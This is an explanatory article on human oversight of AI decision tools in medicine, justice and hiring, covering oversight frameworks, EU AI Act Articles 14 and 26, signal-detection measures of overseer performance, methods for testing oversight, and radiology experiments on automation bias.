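# Human oversight of AI in medicine, justice and other high-stakes fields: the open research questions

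## What is human oversight of AI, and who must provide it?

Many hospitals run CT scans of the head through AI software that looks for acute bleeding. The software highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a haemorrhage. A radiologist then compares the scan with the software's output and signs a report that the emergency team acts on. If the software misses a bleed or flags one that is not there, the hospital expects the radiologist to notice and correct the error.

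Human oversight of AI means that people deliberately monitor an AI system and can intervene to reduce the harm it may do. The overseer is the person assigned to that job, often an expert in the field, such as a radiologist. An override is a decision by the overseer that departs from what the AI recommended. It can help the patient, as when a radiologist reports a bleed that the software missed. A harmful override replaces a right answer with a wrong one, as when a radiologist dismisses a correct flag.

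The same arrangement exists outside medicine. Before deciding whether to release a defendant, a judge may see a risk score, which is a number or category that predicts an outcome such as rearrest. A caseworker may see one before deciding whether to investigate a family. In each of these settings, the argument for using AI in a serious decision depends heavily on the person who reviews its output.

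### Defining the job

In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy, law and related fields met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work out what the job of overseeing an AI system involves. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) turned the discussions into a framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

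The definition requires oversight to be deliberate, so it does not count as oversight when a ward doctor happens to glance at a scan and spots a missed bleed. Someone has to assign the role, train the person who fills it and give that person a place in the organisation. The definition also judges oversight by its effect on harm, so proof that a radiologist signed every report does not show whether the oversight is effective.

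Reducing harm can be more or less demanding for the radiologist. The least demanding level is handover, where the radiologist takes over when the software breaks down or receives a scan it can't handle. Error detection is harder, because the software appears to be working and the radiologist has to recognise that a particular output is wrong. Synergy is harder still, because the radiologist has to override the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, so that the pair performs better than either would separately. An arrangement can work well for handover and very badly for synergy, so a claim that oversight works means little unless it specifies the level.

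### The task, and the oversight of the task

Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task from the oversight of that task. In one of their examples, head CT, the task is to find an acute haemorrhage in time. It involves the software, the radiologists or emergency clinicians who use it, and the clinical protocols and image archive they work with. The oversight involves a senior radiologist who audits decisions, a clinical safety officer who watches for drift (a change in the software's performance over time), any tools that log diagnoses or flag likely mistakes, and the hours the hospital sets aside for this work. One person can hold several of these roles. The front-line radiologist who uses the software to reach a diagnosis is also the first person who can overrule it.

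The framework divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight means reviewing individual outputs before they take effect, as when the radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient. Systemic oversight means reviewing the system's behaviour over many cases, which leads to its repair, restriction or withdrawal. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual obligations. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to require the developer to retrain the model.

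Radiologists checking individual scans can miss a software fault that only becomes clear across many cases. Suppose that after a scanner upgrade the software starts to mistake harmless calcium deposits for blood. Each radiologist sees a false alarm or two per shift and correctly overrides them, but the fault is still there a month later because no single radiologist has seen enough cases to recognise a pattern. The safety officer who reviews the month's overrides can see it. A governance committee can then limit the software to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected uses and report the fault to the vendor. None of this happens unless the radiologists' corrections reach the people who review the totals, so the systemic layer of oversight depends on the real-time layer for its information.

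Some definitions of oversight are narrower. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically someone with the authority to influence its operation or effects. It treats monitoring the system's performance as an additional duty that an overseer might have, not as part of oversight itself. Markus Langer and Kevin Baum, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on the Dagstuhl framework, which includes that monitoring. The wider definition seems better for hospitals and courts, because some of the worst errors, such as a tool's poor performance for one group of patients, are almost invisible in any single case.

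### What an overseer needs

The narrower paper is most useful for its account of the overseer. Sterz and colleagues start from the premise that oversight exists to mitigate risk, and they identify four conditions an overseer must meet to achieve this.

Causal power means that the overseer can change something that matters. Watching is not enough, and neither is what the paper calls a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that does not work. In the CT case, suppose the software also sorts the reading queue and puts scans it rates as unlikely to show bleeding at the bottom. If it misses a bleed, that scan may sit unopened for two hours. The radiologist who then reads it can correct the report, but too late to prevent the harm, and never had any control over the queue.

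Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the situation to see that there is a risk and what would avert it. This knowledge need not be perfect. A radiologist may see "probability of haemorrhage: 4%" without ever having learned that the software often misses thin bleeds along the inside of the skull. That radiologist has full authority to override the software, but no particular reason to check that area more closely.

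Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion and monotony both undermine this. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Similarly, a radiologist in the eleventh hour of a night shift, after a long run of normal scans that the software labeled correctly, has the knowledge and authority to oversee the software but lacks the attention.

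Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests. Overseers can fail this condition through bad faith, but ordinary incentives are probably a more common cause. If the department rewards the number of scans read per hour, and each disagreement with the software means filling in a form, a radiologist may let a doubtful output stand. Sterz and colleagues raise this problem about accountability in general. Having to explain their decisions can make overseers more careful, but it can also deter them from overriding the AI when they expect to have no good explanation. Sterz and colleagues also describe role conflicts, which arise when the overseer also uses the AI to do their work. Their example is a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. A radiologist who must both clear the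 queue and question the software's output has a milder version of this conflict.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny even when other evidence contradicts it, affects several of these conditions. In a phrase that Sterz and colleagues take from earlier research, people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias grows more likely as the system improves, because it is reasonable to attend to something else when software is nearly always right. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues see this first as a loss of epistemic access, since the overseer stops gathering the evidence that would expose an error. It may then also become a failure of self-control or of intention.

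A related effect comes from the order in which people see information. A judge who reads a high risk score before weighing the case will tend to notice the facts that fit it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it can happen even when the judge has no particular trust in computers.

The first three conditions together match a common philosophical account of moral responsibility, so the paper compresses its proposal into a formula: effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Turned around, the formula has some bite. A radiologist who had no power over the queue, or no way of knowing where the software fails, was not morally responsible for preventing that harm, whatever the signature on the report suggests. (The law on liability can come out differently, and Sterz and colleagues warn against equating the two.)

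The conditions do not specify how effective oversight must be in a given setting. Their definitions use the words "sufficient" and "fitting", which are intentionally vague because a factory robot and an admissions tool require different things. However, the conditions are more useful for finding out why oversight failed than for proving that it will succeed. A radiologist might appear to meet all four and still miss the bleed, and only data on actual readings would show how often that happens.

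### What European law requires

The European Union has written human oversight into general law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, as well as AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. The Act splits the oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For the CT software, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

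Article 14 is about design. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build those measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way the system must enable the overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

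- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to spot anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a public place. At least two competent people must each verify a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

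According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system in use. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The Act therefore includes both real-time oversight, through the power to override, and something close to systemic oversight, through the duty to monitor and suspend. Deployers must also tell people when a system helps to make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III. This article therefore requires notice for a loan applicant, but not for a patient whose scan is processed by software that is high-risk only as a medical device.

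Of the four conditions, the law covers power and knowledge well but barely addresses motive. Sterz and colleagues match the override and stop provisions to causal power and self-control, and the provisions on understanding and interpretation to epistemic access. They find little direct equivalent for fitting intentions, although the Act's penalties give organisations a reason to comply. They also note that Article 14 requires overseers to be able to interpret the output but does not mention the input. A radiologist, for example, may need to know that the software received a blurred scan. The provision on automation bias looks like the weakest of the five, because it requires only awareness of the bias, and overseers can be aware of a bias without resisting it.

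### When the duties begin, and for whom

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to apply in August 2026 to stand-alone systems and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley. Legislators postponed them because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as employment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a regulated product or part of one.

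Systems already on the market before the rules begin to apply to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further units of the same type and model, but it ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Until then, an authority could keep using an unchanged risk-scoring tool to inform its decisions even if the tool does not meet Article 14. The same regulation softened the general duty to train staff about AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it, although overseers must still be competent.

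Medical devices remain under the AI Act's high-risk rules. The industry's trade body, MedTech Europe, wrote in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it had argued for a single route to compliance through the existing device regulations, the kind of exemption that machinery received. CT software that needs an outside body's approval as a medical device will therefore have to meet Article 14 directly from August 2028.

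This may not last, because by August 2027 the Commission must adopt rules that can limit certain requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. Article 26 is not among those requirements. A more drastic pending change, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would move medical devices to the part of the Act that now includes machinery (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The European Parliament planned to vote on the wider device reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

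For products in that part of the Act, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies directly. The Commission has to write equivalents of the design requirements into machinery law, but the list of what it must carry over omits Article 26. If medical devices were treated the same way, vendors would probably still have to design for oversight, but EU law could stop requiring hospitals to provide a competent overseer. That would be odd, because oversight depends so much on staffing and time.

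The United States has no general federal law like Article 14, so the duties of overseers such as radiologists and judges depend on the rules of each sector. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device. Some other decision-support software is exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In criminal cases, state statutes and court decisions govern how a judge may use a risk score.

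### The open questions

Gaube and colleagues sort the open questions into three groups. The operational questions are about which monitoring and intervention capabilities an overseer needs for oversight to be meaningful. Signals of trouble may be probabilities rather than clear alarms, and they may drift or appear only in aggregate. It is unclear which signals a radiologist should see and which should go to the safety officer. Intervention can be just as hard to specify, because the right response to a bad output may be to correct the report, retrain the model or fix the data that feeds it.

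The socio-technical group covers when it is reasonable to give a human this job at all, and how to set goals that a human can meet. People are bad at watching passively for long periods. Explanations of an AI's output do not guarantee that the overseer understands it, and productivity targets can reward overseers for accepting outputs quickly. Sterz and colleagues, drawing on earlier critics, note the irony that organisations often bring in AI to improve on human experts and then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes. The framework also covers how overseers can maintain the expertise they need throughout a career, since routine use of AI may erode it.

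The last group of questions concerns governance. One is how to evaluate whether oversight is effective, given that even compliance with a text like Article 14 is hard to test. Without an answer, oversight can become symbolic. An organisation points to the human in the process, and that person takes the blame for a failure that began with the design or the staffing. The framework also leaves open what regulators and designers should do where meaningful oversight is not achievable.

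## How can anyone tell whether oversight is working?

The override rate is the easiest measure of oversight to collect, since software can log its own output alongside the final decision, but it doesn't reliably show whether oversight is working. A rate near zero may mean that overseers approve whatever they see, and a high rate may mean that they are paying attention or that the AI is poor.

Doctors who prescribe by computer get automatic warnings about doses and drug interactions. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of such warnings, depending on the study. The usual explanation is that the warnings are too frequent and too crude, but there are at least five other reasons. Clinicians may know something the chart omits, such as that the patient has stopped taking the tablets. They may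 read the same facts differently, or agree with the advice but have no time to act on it at this visit. A clinic protocol may require something else, or they may lack the confidence to carry out the recommendation. Several of these reasons have no bearing on whether the AI was wrong.

Agreement is just as hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues imagine three clinicians who receive the same sound advice to start a drug for heart failure. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug overrides the advice and refers the patient to cardiology. Another junior clinician accepts it because she accepts 95% of everything. In the log, she looks as good an overseer as the internist, because the log doesn't record whether a clinician would have noticed if the AI had been wrong. Singh and colleagues work for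 a company, Altitude, and have not yet published data that validate their scheme, but the example does not depend on data.

### Review as signal detection

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how well people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to oversight. The signal is an error in the AI's output, which the overseer has to report. Intervening on an error is a hit, letting it stand is a miss, and intervening on a correct output is a false alarm, which in practice means a harmful override.

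The theory separates the radiologist's sensitivity from their threshold for intervening, which an override rate mixes together. Suppose each output causes the radiologist some doubt. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It measures how well the radiologist can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and it is zero if they can't tell them apart at all. The threshold is the amount of doubt at which the radiologist intervenes. With a lower threshold, the radiologist catches more errors but also spoils more correct outputs.

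Some remedies change radiologists' sensitivity, and others change their threshold. Teaching them that the software misses thin bleeds along the skull might raise their sensitivity. Making them fill in a form for every override raises their threshold without improving their sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026) use the same distinction to analyse interface design, which can also shift the threshold. For example, a warning banner that makes radiologists more suspicious of every output increases both hits and false alarms, so the banner will look like a success in a study that reports only the hits.

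### The break-even rule

Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. Let h be the share of those errors that the overseer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. Review then removes e·h errors per output and adds (1−e)·f new ones, so the error rate after review is

e − e·h + (1−e)·f.

This is lower than e only if

**e·h > (1−e)·f.**

Suppose the CT software produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong. The radiologist corrects 30 of the 50 and also changes 48 of the 950 correct ones.

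| | AI wrong (50) | AI right (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist changes the output | 30 hits | 48 false alarms |
| Radiologist lets it stand | 20 misses | 902 correct acceptances |

Before review there were 50 errors. Afterwards there are 68: the 20 that the radiologist missed and the 48 that the radiologist introduced.

This radiologist tells good outputs from bad fairly well, overriding 60% of the wrong ones (the hit rate) and about 5% of the correct ones (the false alarm rate). The measure of this ability, d′, is the difference between the two rates after each is converted to its position on a standard normal curve. Here it is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. But there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so even a small false alarm rate produces many harmful overrides.

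Solving the inequality for e gives the break-even point, f/(h+f), which here is about 7.8%. In 1,000 cases, the same hit and false alarm rates would cut 200 errors to 120 if the software were wrong 20% of the time, but would turn 20 errors into more than 57 if it were wrong 2% of the time. h and f are also unlikely to stay the same, because people check less when the software is nearly always right. A hospital that has measured its oversight therefore has to measure it again after the vendor ships a better model.

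The radiologist in the example could do better without any gain in skill. If doubt about correct outputs and doubt about wrong ones follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold for someone with a d′ of 1.9 is much higher than the one this radiologist uses. At that threshold, the radiologist would change only about 20 outputs, correcting 14 errors and spoiling 6 good outputs. That would leave 42 errors, slightly fewer than the 50 the AI makes alone.

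The rule compares review with the AI alone, but other standards are possible. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, note that oversight might count as successful if the human and the AI together beat the AI, or merely if they do no worse than the unaided human. Suppose unaided radiologists would have made 90 errors on the same 1,000 scans. Then 68 errors would fail the first standard but meet the second. A hospital should compare against whatever it would otherwise use, whether that is the software alone or unaided radiologists.

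### When some errors are worse than others

The calculation so far assumes that every error does the same harm, which is rarely true. Let a be the average harm that a correction prevents, and b the average harm that a harmful override causes. Review then reduces harm only if e·h·a > (1−e)·f·b. In the example, a has to be more than 1.6 times b, because the radiologist changed 48 correct outputs to wrong ones and corrected only 30 errors.

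Suppose the software's 50 errors were all missed bleeds, and the 48 errors the radiologist added were all healthy scans reported as bleeds. A missed bleed can kill, while a false alarm usually leads to another look and some anxiety. If a missed bleed is ten times as bad, the review cuts the total harm from 500 units to 248 (20 remaining missed bleeds at 10 units each, plus 48 false alarms), even though it raises the number of errors.

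Review can also reduce the number of errors while increasing harm. A radiologist might remove 30 of the software's false positives but also dismiss 10 real bleeds that it had flagged. Errors would fall from 50 to 30, but if a missed bleed counts as ten times as harmful as a false positive, the review would have prevented 30 units of harm and caused 100.

The ratio also determines how often an overseer should intervene. If all errors are equally bad, the first radiologist should change about 20 outputs in 1,000. If missed bleeds are ten times as bad, the best number is about 130. The radiologist changed 78, which is too many or too few depending on a value judgment that the hospital may never have made explicitly. Physicians typically weigh the two types of error differently because the consequences differ, according to *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*.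 In a criminal court, the ratio compares the harm of a needless detention with the harm of a crime that detention would have prevented, and people disagree about that far more than they do about bleeds.

### Where the numbers could come from

To estimate h and f, someone has to know which outputs were wrong, and because errors are rare, that means checking many outputs. Even if a panel of experts verified all 1,000 outputs in the example, the 95% confidence interval for the increase of 18 errors would run from about 1 to 35, assuming the cases are independent. A hospital that verified 200 outputs would learn almost nothing about whether its review helps.

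Recording the overseer's judgment both before and after they see the AI's output provides more information about each case. Schlicker and colleagues did this with half of the 48 physicians in their experiment, who classified a heart sound recording, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. If the correct classification is known, the record shows whether physicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's, or the reverse. But the procedure also changes the oversight being measured, because physicians who must commit to an answer first are doing a different task from those who see the AI's output straight away. The first answers aren't a clean baseline either, because working with the AI affected how physicians judged cases even before they saw its output. As the researchers made the AI less reliable, physicians became less confident in their first answers,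 although those answers were no less accurate.

Planting known errors solves the problem that real errors are rare. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. A hospital could occasionally show a radiologist a false output and reveal it before the report goes out. Fifty planted errors would measure h as precisely as 1,000 ordinary outputs from software with a 5% error rate. They would not measure f, though, and a radiologist who knows about the test may become more suspicious of every output. A planted error could also slip through and affect a patient's care.

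The result of a test that plants errors can also depend on which errors are planted. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers each saw a student's exercise with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so the teachers could work out the fair grade. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the planted grade too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers attributed the planted grade to either a colleague or an AI. When it was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up 22% further from the fair grade than those who thought it came from a colleague. When it was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. A test that planted only lenient errors would therefore have missed the problem. Grading is very different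 from radiology, and each teacher saw only one exercise, but a hospital that plants only missed bleeds also risks overlooking problems with other kinds of error.

Randomised trials can show what would have happened to similar patients without the AI, which planted errors cannot. The most direct design compares experts who use the AI with experts who don't. Such a trial can favour the assisted experts even if the AI alone would have done better still. To check for this, researchers can run the software on the unaided cases and store its output without showing it to the experts, an option that Wang and Baiocchi (2026) mention in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They add that a trial that finds no effect doesn't prove the advice useless, since the tool may be presenting good advice badly.

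Audits compare past decisions with what happened later. They are cheap and cover real work, but the correct answer becomes known for only some cases, and the overseer's decision often determines which. The definitive diagnosis of a thyroid nodule, for example, comes from surgically removed tissue. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, warn that data sets with complete results may leave out the low-risk nodules that matter most for avoiding biopsies. If the AI flags a nodule and the doctor wrongly overrides it and sends the patient home, the error goes unnoticed unless the cancer grows. In court, a judge who detains a defendant will never learn whether that person would have been rearrested if released. A hospital can reduce the problem by sending a random sample of cases to an independent expert, whatever the overseer decided, but a court has no equivalent.

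### Effects that change with use

All of these methods can give a correct answer that stops being correct. Someone who has used a tool for six months may trust it more than on the first day, or may have learned to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour. They propose that trials estimate four separate effects, all measured at the same point in time:

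- The **global effect** compares people who have had assistance all along with people who have never had it.
- The **immediate effect** compares people who receive assistance for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The **habituation effect** compares people who have had it all along with people who receive it for the first time.
- The **skilling effect** compares people who have just lost it with people who have never had it.

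Suppose that in month six, radiologists who have never used the software are right on 88% of scans. Those who get it that month are right on 93%, those who have used it from the start on 90%, and those who have just lost it on 85%. The immediate effect is +5 points (93 − 88) and the habituation effect is −3 (90 − 93), which add up to a global effect of +2. The skilling effect is −3 (85 − 88). A one-day study would have found only the +5 and missed the later fall to +2. The decline could come from radiologists accepting everything the software suggests or from ignoring it all, and the accuracy figures would not show which, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the radiologists as well.

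Many trials make this hard to see because they randomise each decision, so the same doctor has the AI for one patient and not for the next. The doctor then never builds up the habits of someone who uses it every time. Wang and Baiocchi work out the resulting bias for a simple model in which people agree with the AI more often the more they have used it. In a long trial the estimate of the global effect is off by

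−(1−p)(2μ−1)β,

where p is the share of decisions with assistance, μ is the AI's accuracy, and β is how much full exposure raises the chance of agreement. If half the decisions have assistance, the AI is right 95% of the time and β is 20 percentage points, the trial understates the effect on accuracy by 9 points. It may seem odd that growing automation bias should improve accuracy. In this model it does, because deferring to an AI that is usually right produces more right answers overall, even while the overseer catches fewer of its errors. If people instead lose patience with the AI each time it makes a mistake, the same type of trial overstates the benefit.

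Their remedy is a design they call the stepped double wedge. Some decision-makers always have assistance, some never do, some start at staggered times, and some stop at staggered times. Hospitals already run stepped wedge trials, which use the same staggered starts. At each point, the researchers can compare new users with long-term users, and people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it.

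The drawback of the double wedge is that it can require many decision-makers. In simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the global effect more accurately than randomising each decision only when there were at least about 175 decision-makers with strong habituation, or about 3,700 with weak habituation. Few hospitals employ 175 radiologists, so such a trial would need several hospitals. The stronger reason to use the design is to separate the other three effects, which a trial that randomises each decision can't easily do.

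The analysis also assumes that colleagues do not influence each other, and that the algorithm stays fixed and gives a single recommendation. Large language models don't fit the assumptions about the algorithm, because they write free text and can adapt to the person using them. A trial of such a model would have to track changes in both the model and its user, which Wang and Baiocchi leave to future work.

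### Testing compliance with Article 14

From December 2027, regulators may have to decide whether a high-risk system meets the EU's requirement of effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places the options between two extremes. At one extreme, an auditor uses a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether overseers have been trained. This is cheap, but a hospital could tick every box while its radiologists miss most of the errors. At the other, the auditor has overseers monitor the system for a set time and counts how many bad outputs they detect and override correctly. This measures what the law requires, but it takes expertise in running user studies, the results may not transfer from one workplace to another, and the test may need repeating whenever the software or the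 staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing where its results are unclear. That seems sensible for cost, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, and that error would go untested.

The provision on automation bias is especially hard to enforce because it concerns awareness, which is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, expect some providers to read it as requiring only a notice in the manual. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a notice that changes nothing is not enough. They think actual automation bias could be evidence that a provider or deployer failed in its duty.

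But then someone has to prove that the bias occurred, and one decision is rarely enough evidence. A radiologist who approved a wrong output may have accepted it without checking, or may have studied the scan and agreed. Laux and Ruschemeier think re-enacting the situation as an experiment would usually cost too much, and they expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions and the records. Time stamps, for instance, might show that a caseworker approved forty files in ten minutes.

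Sometimes there is no agreed correct answer against which to judge an overseer. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which a provider promises that its hiring software will select minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so by the provider's standard the output is unfair and the overseer should object. The employer may look at the candidates and conclude that the selection was fair. Either conclusion might hold under EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on statistics. Until someone chooses a standard, nobody can say whether an overseer who accepted the output missed an error or was right to accept it. Judicial decisions are even harder to assess, because the outcome of a legal procedure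 can be checked only through another legal procedure.

Testing only for automation bias is also risky because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, providers may have an incentive to design systems that push overseers to correct too much. In the CT example, a radiologist who overrode every output would catch all 50 errors and show no automation bias, but would also override 950 good outputs. A fair test of Article 14 has to count both the errors overseers catch and the good outputs they wrongly override.

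Technical standards could settle some of this, but they are unfinished. In February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) described a single forthcoming standard, EN 18229-1, that would cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards bodies have since split it. The draft of Part 1 that CEN-CENELEC put out for comment in May, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards institute DIN lists with an edition date of September 2026 in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). This draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Because it applies to every sector, it is unlikely to tell a hospital what hit rate its radiologists need. Outsiders have also found the process hard to follow, and in November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa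 Anjinho, pressed the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that, in the meantime, only contracts can settle whether the human fallback is real. A hospital buying CT software now could make the purchase conditional on a trial period with planted errors and an independent second reading of a random sample of scans. This would let the hospital estimate both h and f before the law requires either estimate.

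## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Researchers can measure how many AI errors clinicians catch by deliberately planting errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard classification of breast findings, which helps determine what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

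| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Out of 12 wrong AI suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist corrected two or three, and a very experienced one corrected five or six. The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

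The radiologists also misrated about a fifth of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was right. If those rates hold for the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced group got about 38% of them wrong. They would have got only 30% wrong by copying every suggestion. The very experienced group got about 29% wrong, which is barely better than copying.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, accepts that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not that it shows how large the effect would be in routine screening. The AI was simulated, it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment also did not test radiologists without AI. Right suggestions probably raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have managed alone, so the drop from 80% to 20% overstates how much wrong suggestions lowered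 it.

A later experiment provides the missing baseline. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 cases twice, first unaided and six weeks later with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included many cases on which the product had erred, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 false alarms. The median reader caught 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when reading unaided, but 39% when using the AI. The absence of a mark was enough to lower detection, even though the AI had made no false statement to the readers.

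On the false-alarm cases, however, readers did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided, but only two did so with the AI. The AI had marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the low scores may have reassured the readers.

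Readers with the AI called fewer women back, whichever kind of error it made. This looks like a change in their threshold for recall at least as much as a loss of ability to see cancer. Some of the drop could also be a general change between the two rounds, because everyone read the cases unaided first.

The problem is older than current AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes a 2004 study of mammogram reading in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. The proportion of wrong advice that clinicians miss varies widely with the task and the type of error, and no single figure from these experiments would apply at another hospital.

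### Whether experience and training help

Experience seems to protect people who read scans against some AI errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. On some scans the AI flagged a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each group contributed only 30 such ratings, so this is weak evidence that false flags don't affect very experienced readers.

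The experienced screening readers in the study by Taib and colleagues did miss cancers. An expert can inspect a mark on a normal blood vessel and recognise what it is, but to find a cancer the AI hasn't marked, they have to search the whole image as carefully as if the AI weren't there. That may be why experience helped more with false alarms than with missed cancers, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

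Clinicians with similar training also differ widely in whether they catch wrong advice. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with written diagnostic advice. The advice was wrong in two cases. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis in both of those cases and another 28% gave the right one in both. Among the other doctors, who had less training in reading X-rays, the figures were 42% and 17%. Some of the doctors who misdiagnosed both cases had good scores overall. None of the characteristics measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted which doctors would follow wrong advice. A hospital therefore can't pick its most reliable overseers by seniority or general accuracy alone.

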